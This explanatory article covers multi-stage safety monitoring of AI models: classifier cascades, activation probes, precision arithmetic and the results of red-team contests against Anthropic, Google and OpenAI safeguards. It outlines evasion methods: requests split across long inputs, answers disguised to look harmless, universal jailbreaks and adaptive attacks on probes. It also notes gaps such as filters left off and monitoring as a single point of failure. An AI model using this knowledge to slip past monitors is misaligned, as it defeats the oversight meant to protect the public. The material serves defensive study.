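# Multi-stage monitoring of AI outputs: detection, escalation, feedback and verification

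## Why AI outputs are checked in several stages

Multi-stage monitoring checks an AI model's outputs with a series of detectors, most of which check only a fraction of what the previous one checked. The first detector uses little compute and checks every output. A more accurate detector, which uses more compute, checks the outputs that the first flags as suspicious. People review a small remainder, and the company that runs the model uses their findings to improve the detectors. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use these systems mainly against misuse, such as attempts to get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The same methods can catch harmful actions by the models themselves.

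Suppose an employee of a food company asks a model how a certain bacterium survives refrigeration. While the model writes, a very small classifier scores how likely the exchange (the input and the response together) is to be harmful, and it updates the score as the response grows. If the score stays low, the employee receives the answer. If the score passes a set level, the system escalates the exchange to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the answer continues or stops. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such a system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment that recorded the system's verdicts without acting on them. The first classifier escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

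What the employee sees after a block depends on the product. Anthropic's Fable models are the strongest it offers to the general public. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic says that most blocked requests to these models can go to a less capable model instead, with a notice of the switch. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it.

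The exchange also goes into a log. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps business customers' traffic to its most capable models for 30 days. By default, no employee can read it. A flag is one of the reasons a small group of approved reviewers can open an exchange, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they do. If a reviewer finds that the question about refrigeration was harmless, the company can use the mistake to help correct the classifier. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train its safety team's models on flagged conversations. Reports from users whose requests were wrongly blocked also help correct the classifier.

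### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier here is a model that scores how likely an exchange or action is to be harmful. It is usually separate from the model that writes the answers, though some very small classifiers work from that model's internal activations. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags or escalates a case. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

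Four quantities describe the result. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before any check. Precision follows from the other three:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

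When harmful cases are very rare, the second term in the formula's denominator is much larger than the first, so nearly all flags are mistakes even if the classifier is good. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 99% of flags are correct.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and checks them with one classifier that has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

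| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. For every harmful exchange that the classifier catches, it flags 111 harmless ones.

The 0.01% base rate in this example is invented but plausible. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models and found self-harm in 0.04% of them and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. Rarity on this scale also makes accuracy useless as a measure, because a classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the exchanges in the table correctly.

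### Why one check is not enough

The company in the example could block everything its classifier flags, but it would then refuse 9,999 harmless requests a day to stop 90 harmful ones. It could instead have people read the flagged requests first. At five minutes each, that would take about 840 hours a day, the work of 105 full-time reviewers, and users would have to wait for the review before getting an answer.

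Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it also lets more harmful exchanges through. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless exchanges.

The remaining option is to build a better classifier and run it on everything, but this is expensive. An earlier, single-stage version of Anthropic's system added 23% to the cost of computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues cite these figures as the reason it was hard to deploy.

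A second stage eases this dilemma because the system no longer has to refuse every exchange that the first classifier flags. Wrongly flagging 9,999 harmless exchanges is acceptable if the only consequence is that a better classifier checks them. The better classifier has to run on only about 1% of the traffic, and about one in 112 of the exchanges it receives is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 at the start. But no later stage receives the ten harmful exchanges that the first stage missed, so a first stage needs very high recall above all.

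How many false alarms a company should accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which arithmetic alone cannot settle. The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an extreme case. Anthropic tuned the model's classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the company had chosen to block almost everything in biology. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, describes how asking the model "What is protein?" led to a downgrade to a weaker model.

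Anthropic, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), defended the choice on two grounds: misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model. This was more than a change of threshold, because the company also changed what it allows. The 85% figure does not measure recall. On recall, Anthropic reported only that it had checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content.

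### Blocking an output and checking it afterwards

A check that can block an output has to finish before the user sees that output. Images can be checked after they are generated and before they are shown. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, as OpenAI described it in April 2026, a monitor checks the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Text usually appears as the model writes it, so if a check finishes late, part of the answer is already on the screen. Every blocking check therefore has a time limit, and because it runs on live traffic, it has a cost limit too.

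Offline monitoring checks outputs after the user has received them, so it cannot prevent the first harm. However, it can use slower and stronger classifiers and compare many exchanges with one another. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said that more powerful offline classifiers would look for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what its training or guards should prevent.

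In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had given this use of offline monitoring less emphasis because the results were not actionable enough. Yet four months later it began to require the 30-day logs described above, saying that some attacks, such as espionage and data extortion campaigns, become visible only across many requests. Later in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended offline monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

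These decisions are compatible. The February judgement concerned jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, where one detailed answer may be enough to cause harm and finding it later cannot undo that. Offline checks are more useful where harm builds up over days or where no single exchange looks wrong.

### Origins

The idea of a cascade comes from computer vision. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, wanted to find faces in images at 15 frames per second. An image contains about 50,000 regions to check, of which at most a few dozen hold a face. Their detector had 38 stages. A first stage could be as simple as two comparisons of brightness, which took about 60 processor instructions, with a threshold so low that it found every face in a validation set and wrongly passed 40% of everything else. The later stages were more complex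 and rarely ran. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones called such a first stage a pre-filter, which either rejects a region for good or passes it on for more checking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitoring Google's language models, treats the face detector as the foundational work for today's cascades. The analogy is limited because people who misuse AI models, unlike faces, adapt to the detector.

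The feedback loop developed separately in content moderation. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's real traffic, and that a random sample of that traffic contained too few harmful examples to train on. They used active learning, in which the current classifier scored a large random sample, people labelled a selection weighted towards examples with harmful or uncertain scores, and the team trained the next version on those labels. The selection contained up to 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling did.

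In 2026 the leading companies combine both ideas. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier to decide which exchanges need closer analysis. Both companies also use human review and offline monitoring.

### Four questions about any stage

Systems differ in their parts and in what companies call them, but the same four questions apply to every stage, whether it is a classifier or a team of reviewers.

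1. What goes in? A stage can judge only what it receives. The checks on Anthropic's Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A classifier that receives the answer without the question may miss a harmful meaning that depends on both.

2. What does it decide? Two first stages can look alike and answer different questions. In one of the OpenAI systems that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first classifier determines whether an exchange concerns biology at all, whereas their own looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. The available outcomes differ too. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists one between allowing an answer and stopping it, which is to add instructions that steer the model towards a safer response.

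3. What does it pass on? A stage may hand over the exchange alone, or its own score as well, or a summary in place of the original. Whatever it leaves out, the next stage has to do without.

4. How would anyone know that it had failed? False positives come to light because people complain about them. A missed case produces no complaint, and a stage that has stopped running looks much like a stage with nothing to catch. Anthropic sends identical sets of test prompts to each platform that offers its models, to confirm that the same content is blocked on all of them. Such a test covers only the routes that the prompts take. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on one body of traffic for eleven months.

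Even when everything is running, the ten harmful exchanges that the classifier missed in the worked example are unmarked in the log among 989,901 harmless ones. Random audits of unflagged exchanges can find them, but a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 exchanges, on average, to find each one.

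## Checking an answer while it is being written

A check that can stop an answer has to keep up with the model writing it, which limits how much computation the check can use. The available methods differ mainly in how much of the answer's meaning they capture for the computation they use.

### Rules, classifiers, prompted models and probes

A fixed rule takes almost no computation and works when the forbidden thing can be specified exactly. At launch, OpenAI barred its ChatGPT agent, which browses the web on a user's behalf, from certain websites, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Rules fail when the decision depends on meaning. A list of forbidden words misses any paraphrase, and it stops a chemistry teacher who uses one of the words innocently.

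A small classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise wordings that nobody listed in advance. How far it generalises depends on those examples and on its knowledge of the subject, which is limited in a small model. A large general model has far more knowledge, and a company can ask it whether an exchange is harmful without training it for the task. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

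Guard models are language models trained to judge content, and some of them take a written policy as input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download, reads a policy together with the content and reasons about whether the policy forbids the content. A company can therefore change its rules by editing the policy, without collecting new examples and retraining. But the model has to read the policy and reason about it in every case, so it is better suited to a second stage than to a first.

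A probe avoids most of the extra computation by reusing work that the guarded model has already done. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, a model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build a probe, and each new model needs a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that activation patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes its probes separately for each.

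Tests from early 2025 suggest that a detector's general understanding matters more than its specialisation. Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, described the tests in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. Specialised products did worse than general models given a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful prompts in some of the most dangerous categories. Some products flagged everything in a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, because they had learned to recognise the form of an attack but very little about what makes a request harmful.

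The sample was small, with five specialised products plus Meta's Llama Guard, which the researchers tested only on plain prompts. Prompt Guard was built to detect jailbreaks, which partly explains its failure on plain questions. The researchers also had no access to the monitors that the large AI companies use. Still, the best of the specialised products was NVIDIA's NeMo, which passes the prompt to a general model, in this case GPT-3.5 Turbo. A detector's performance seems to depend on whether it has a capable language model inside it. A probe meets that condition in an unusual way, by reading the internal state of the model it monitors.

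The same researchers found that models often answered questions they would have classified as harmful, which is a reason to run a separate check even if the guarded model could do the judging itself. They asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. The classification and the answer disagreed on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large.

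### Why the question and the answer belong together

A check on the input alone can block a request before the model writes anything, so no harmful text reaches the user and no computation is wasted on a forbidden answer. However, it has to predict the answer's content from the request. A check on the output alone examines the text the user would receive, but without the context of the request.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, paired an input classifier that read the prompt with an output classifier that read the answer token by token. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic reported that the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. In a public contest with rewards, participants found one universal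 jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all of the questions in a dangerous field.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that further testing exposed. In some attacks, the harmful request was spread across a long, otherwise harmless input, and its parts came together only once the model began to respond, so the input classifier detected nothing suspicious. In others, the model disguised its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question. Each classifier did its own job adequately, but recognizing the harm required reading the input and output together.

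Such attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers were still more worried than reassured, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes, using the prompt and everything written so far. A disguised answer now has to look harmless alongside the question that explains the disguise. The change required no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when the team gave it whole exchanges. But the input classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, so running it on every answer increased the compute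 needed for the checks by 50%.

### Cutting the cost

To offset that extra compute, the team put a smaller exchange classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the main one. The smaller classifier's threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in the company's internal collection, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the main classifier. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

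Much of that reduction in compute came from a newer base model and a more efficient way of running it, rather than from the cascade. With these changes, the second-stage classifier on its own used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier. Adding the first stage reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8. Because the first stage had to read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the compute that remained. Reducing the total further required a first stage that used almost no compute, which is why the team turned to the probe.

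The paper illustrates the difference in cost with Google's open Gemma models. For a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a check that reads the guarded model's activations. The comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair because the guarded model has to do it anyway to write its answer.

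### How the probe works

At each token *t*, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations from all layers at that token, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sum z(t) is a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The second line turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A raw score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and −3 to about 5%.

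A probe this simple has two problems. A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, and in a live check one high score is enough to stop the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] ÷ 16

An isolated spike now has little effect, but a passage harmful throughout still scores high. Shorter and longer windows both did worse. In live use, the team replaced the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average. This gives a similar result and requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

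The other problem is the training labels. Each exchange has one label, but the probe has to score every token. An ordinary training method penalises the probe at every token whose score disagrees with the exchange's label. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and then only one turns harmful. The paragraph would appear once with each label, so training would push the probe's score there towards 50%, although nothing in the paragraph is harmful.

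The solution was to give the tokens unequal weight in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = Σ w(t) × L(t), where w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) ÷ Σ e^(z̄(s)/τ)

L(t) is the ordinary binary cross-entropy penalty at token *t*. It equals −ln p(t) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p(t)) if it is harmless, where p(t) is computed from the smoothed score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and its denominator sums over all scored tokens so that the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

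Suppose an exchange has four scored positions, with smoothed scores of −3, −3, −3 and 2. The softmax gives the last position 98% of the weight. The loss then depends on the label.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0.57 | 2.09 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well, because its score stayed low during the opening and rose when the harm appeared. Equal weights would still penalize the low opening scores heavily, but softmax weights hardly penalize them. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate answer, and softmax weights make the penalty for it nearly four times as large as equal weights would.

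Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that the probe let through, and using both worked best. The full probe, which read all layers, let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers let through more. The full probe did better than the small first-stage classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as the second-stage classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

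In the tests, an attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer. A flag near the end comes after most of the text has appeared, so the true success rate of the attacks may be higher than reported, as the paper acknowledges.

### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the classifier behind the probe is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model, that Anthropic trained further for the task. The verdict on an escalated exchange depends on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

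final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score therefore still counts after the larger classifier has processed the exchange. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25.

Keeping the probe's score is useful because the two detectors make different mistakes. The probe and the second-stage classifier ranked exchanges from the attack attempts less similarly than the two external classifiers did. A probe combined with the second-stage classifier also let through fewer attacks than the two external classifiers combined. The researchers picked the best weights using the same data they reported results on, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it is. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the effect is probably small.

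In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated only 5.5% of traffic, which keeps the extra computation low. Anthropic estimates it at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate from the same deployment with the original 2025 system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But when the researchers ran their own version of that older design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement over this version is modest. The two intermediate systems refused even less traffic than the final one. The 0.05% is also a share of all requests, including harmful ones, so the false positive rate could be slightly lower.

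### How much more robust is it?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to break them. Participants received eight forbidden questions and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models judged the answers using a scoring guide for each question, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

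| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | 95% confidence interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
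| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to establish the order of the four systems, although the rates fall from top to bottom of the table and the paper concludes that the final system is the most robust. All four confidence intervals overlap. They are calculated from the counts alone, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the oldest one, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

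There is better evidence that exchange classifiers as a group improve on separate checks. The three systems that use them had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would arise between 4% and 5% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the evidence because it treats attempts as independent. One skilled participant who finds a promising approach may make thousands of attempts and account for several successes.

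The organisers also changed the contest for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. They also gave participants sample questions with the scoring guides, which should have made attacks easier to develop and would make the low rates more impressive. The guarded model varied too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the newest. The researchers argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model they guard, but nobody tested the four systems on the same model.

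Even the number of attempts depends partly on the classifiers. To exclude people using their free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only attempts by participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused. A stricter classifier puts more participants above that threshold, which increases the number of attempts counted and lowers the apparent rate of vulnerabilities per attempt.

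The counts of complete successes are consistent with the rates, but the evidence is just as limited. Participants found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after a reported average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against either of the later systems. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

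According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Contest participants had made 569,000 attempts on the same system without finding one. The absence of complete successes in such a contest therefore shows only how hard a system is to break for the people who enter it. The paper reports no comparable result from expert attackers for the final system.

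The savings are much more certain. A reduction from 150 to 3.5 is far too large to be a measurement error, and none of the robustness data suggests that Anthropic weakened its protection to achieve it.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind built probes for a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes these probes, which read only the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to identify because they closely resemble ordinary security work, such as testing one's own network. Length caused another problem, as probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Anthropic's comparisons of probes had largely avoided this problem by cutting every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, but Gemini's users can submit far longer inputs.

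A probe that averages its scores over the whole input can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens, each with a raw score of 5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, so the prompt looks harmless. An attention probe is more flexible because it learns how much weight to give each token, but it flagged too many harmless long inputs.

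The team's MultiMax probe takes the highest score anywhere in the input instead of an average. It does this with several sets of learned weights, called heads, each of which can respond to a different sign of harm, and adds up the results:

score = Σ over heads h of [ maximum over tokens j of v(h) · y(j) ]

Here y(j) is the output of a small neural network applied to the activations at token *j*, and v(h) is the list of weights for head *h*. The 20 harmful tokens now count in full however long the rest of the prompt is. The probe that the team finally selected softens the maximum slightly by sliding a 10-token window along the input, computing a weighted average inside each window, and taking the highest average. Like Anthropic's 16-token smoothing, this makes a single odd token less likely to trigger the probe.

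The researchers found that training directly on long inputs, the obvious alternative, cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

Their cascade also divides the work differently from Anthropic's, using two thresholds. The probe alone classifies prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful. Only the uncertain cases go to a large prompted model, whose classification is final. In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but cannot refuse one. The two-threshold design saves computation on obvious attacks, but it lets a very simple detector block users without a check by the larger model.

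In the Gemini tests, the selected probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash made fewer errors than either alone. The team also reports that such a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These results have wide margins of uncertainty and depend on an error measure that gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic.

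Google has since deployed probes based on this work on Gemini. The researchers do not present them as a solution to determined attackers, because none of their techniques significantly reduced the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Anthropic claims in the summary of its own system that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. That may be true, but the Gemini results show that adaptive attacks can still get past probes.

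### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning model

The version of OpenAI's biology monitor that protected ChatGPT agent in July 2025 first used a fast classifier to check only whether a piece of content concerned biology. If it did, a second model, trained to reason before answering, assigned the content to a category in a detailed list of biological threats and determined whether the user could see it. The monitor checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer.

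Checking the topic first helps because biology is much easier to recognise than harmful intent, and an attacker who wants useful help with a pathogen can hardly avoid the subject. However, the first stage does nothing to separate students from terrorists, so the second stage has to read every biology conversation on the service to tell them apart.

OpenAI published test results for both stages.

| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision | Test material |
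|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content related to biology | 0.960 | 0.737 | Examples resembling real traffic, with machine-made labels |
| Reasoning model | Weapons-related or risky dual-use content | 0.838 | 0.647 | Deliberately difficult examples, labelled by biology experts |

Multiplying the two recall figures does not give the recall of the whole system. The 0.960 is the share of all biology content that the first stage passes on, and the share for harmful biology content could be higher or lower, particularly if users disguise it. The 0.838 comes from a test set that included jailbreaks which had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so recall on ordinary harmful requests is probably higher. Precision on such a set is also a poor guide to precision in actual use, where harmful cases are far rarer.

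The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions of the safeguards. Its testers had access to the monitor's written policy and the reasoning behind its verdicts, which ordinary users cannot see. Over four rounds they found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three attacks that got past some layers but not all. It warned that the defence relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could become a single point of failure.

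OpenAI also acknowledged a gap specific to real-time checks. An agent displays summaries of its reasoning and its actions while it works, so forbidden information could appear there briefly even if the monitor later blocked the final answer. The company judged that information shown this way was unlikely to be detailed enough to be dangerous.

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the monitor covered chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, and probes had been added in two places. In the first stage, topic classifiers based on activations run alongside an updated version of the older classifier, and a flag from any of them triggers escalation. The second stage is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

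In its other use of probes, reserved for higher-risk cases, OpenAI pauses an answer when the model's activations suggest that harmful content may be coming. The reasoning model then examines the conversation, and the answer resumes unless it confirms the harm. Because a false alarm from the probe causes only a short wait, OpenAI can set a sensitive threshold. The pause also gives the slower reasoning model time to finish before the user sees more text.

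SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, including the refusals that OpenAI trains into the model. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, which means nearly five times as many wrongful refusals on this test.

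OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. This separation proved useful in the autumn of 2026, when SecureBio tested whether models would help evade the screening of biological orders. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the new model rarely refused with the outer classifiers switched off, but every variant with the full production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test even without the outer classifiers.

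## How the errors and costs of successive stages add up

A cascade's recall, false alarms and cost can be calculated from those of its stages, as long as each later stage is measured on the cases it actually receives, which differ from ordinary traffic.

### Two stages in series

Take a cascade in which the second stage sees only what the first escalates, and the system flags an exchange only if both stages do. Let R₁ be the first stage's recall, and let R₂ be the share of harmful exchanges reaching the second stage that it catches. Then

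system recall = R₁ × R₂

False positive rates multiply in the same way. If F₁ is the first stage's false positive rate and F₂ is the second stage's rate on the harmless exchanges that the first escalated, the system's rate is F₁ × F₂.

A harmful exchange that the first stage passes as safe is lost to the second, so the system's recall cannot exceed R₁.

Every exchange incurs the first stage's cost, c₁. The escalated fraction, e, incurs the second stage's cost, c₂, as well:

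expected cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

This formula can be checked against the two-classifier cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built before they turned to probes. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the expected cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, as the paper reports. However, the formula also predicts a 2.3-fold saving, while the paper's rounded figures imply about 1.8.

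A first stage saves money only if c₁ + e × c₂ is less than c₂, which means that the share of cases it settles, 1 − e, has to exceed c₁ ÷ c₂. With three or more stages this test can mislead. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with stages that cost 1, 2 and 100. The first settles only 10% of cases, far short of the 50% that the test demands, yet removing it makes the system more expensive:

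with the first stage: 1 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 100 = 12.8

without it: 2 + 0.20 × 100 = 22

The cases it settled were ones that the middle stage would have sent on to the most expensive one.

A free first stage passes the test no matter what share of cases it settles. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring AI agents, fixed rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps and so reduced the cost of monitoring by the same percentage. But the formula includes only cost, and a free rule saves as much money when its verdict is wrong as when it is right.

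### A worked example

The single classifier described earlier, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, caught 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a day's traffic of 1,000,000 and wrongly flagged 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose a cascade handles the same traffic. Its first stage escalates 5.5% of exchanges and has 95% recall. Its second stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 0.75% of the harmless ones.

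| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 95 | 54,905 | 55,000 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 85.5 | 411.8 | 497.3 |

The cascade catches about 85 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 410 harmless ones, so its precision is about 17%, compared with 0.9% for the single classifier. It catches four or five fewer harmful exchanges a day than the single classifier but raises 96% fewer false alarms. Of the 14.5 harmful exchanges the cascade misses, five are missed at the first stage, so a better second stage could catch only the other 9.5.

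Most of these inputs are assumptions. The 5.5% comes from Anthropic's shadow deployment, and the 0.75% is chosen so that total flags roughly match the rate measured there, 0.05% of traffic. The two recall figures and the number of harmful exchanges are invented. A shadow deployment cannot measure them, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained.

Precision depends heavily on the number of harmful exchanges, which is unknown. The same cascade would have a precision of about 2% if there were 10 a day instead of 100, and 68% if there were 1,000.

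### Whether the stages make the same mistakes

Developers usually know each stage's recall on a common test set, but not the second stage's recall on the cases the first escalates. Multiplying the two test figures gives the correct combined recall only if the stages' errors are independent. Medicine has the same problem with tests done in sequence. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how HIV testing starts with a highly sensitive test, then confirms the positives with a more specific one, which can be more expensive. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests' errors relate.

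Dropping the assumption requires one extra term. Let a and b be the recall of two stages, each measured on all harmful cases. The formulas, as given in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, are:

both must flag: recall = a × b + C

either flag suffices: recall = 1 − [(1 − a) × (1 − b) + C]

C is the covariance between the two stages' errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the stages tend to catch and miss the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Each stage's recall limits the values C can take. If both stages have 90% recall, C is between −0.01 and 0.09.

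| Errors of the two stages | C | Both must flag | Either flag suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never miss the same case | −0.01 | 80% | 100% |
| Independent | 0 | 81% | 99% |
| They miss exactly the same cases | 0.09 | 90% | 90% |

When both stages must flag an exchange, shared misses are no disadvantage, because the second stage misses only what the first has already missed. Shared false alarms are a problem, because the second stage repeats the first's mistakes instead of correcting them. If each stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic, the two together flag about 100 of every million harmless exchanges when their errors are independent, and about 10,000 when their errors are identical. When a flag from either stage is enough, shared misses become the problem, because the second stage doesn't catch what the first missed, while shared false alarms keep the total number of false alarms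 down.

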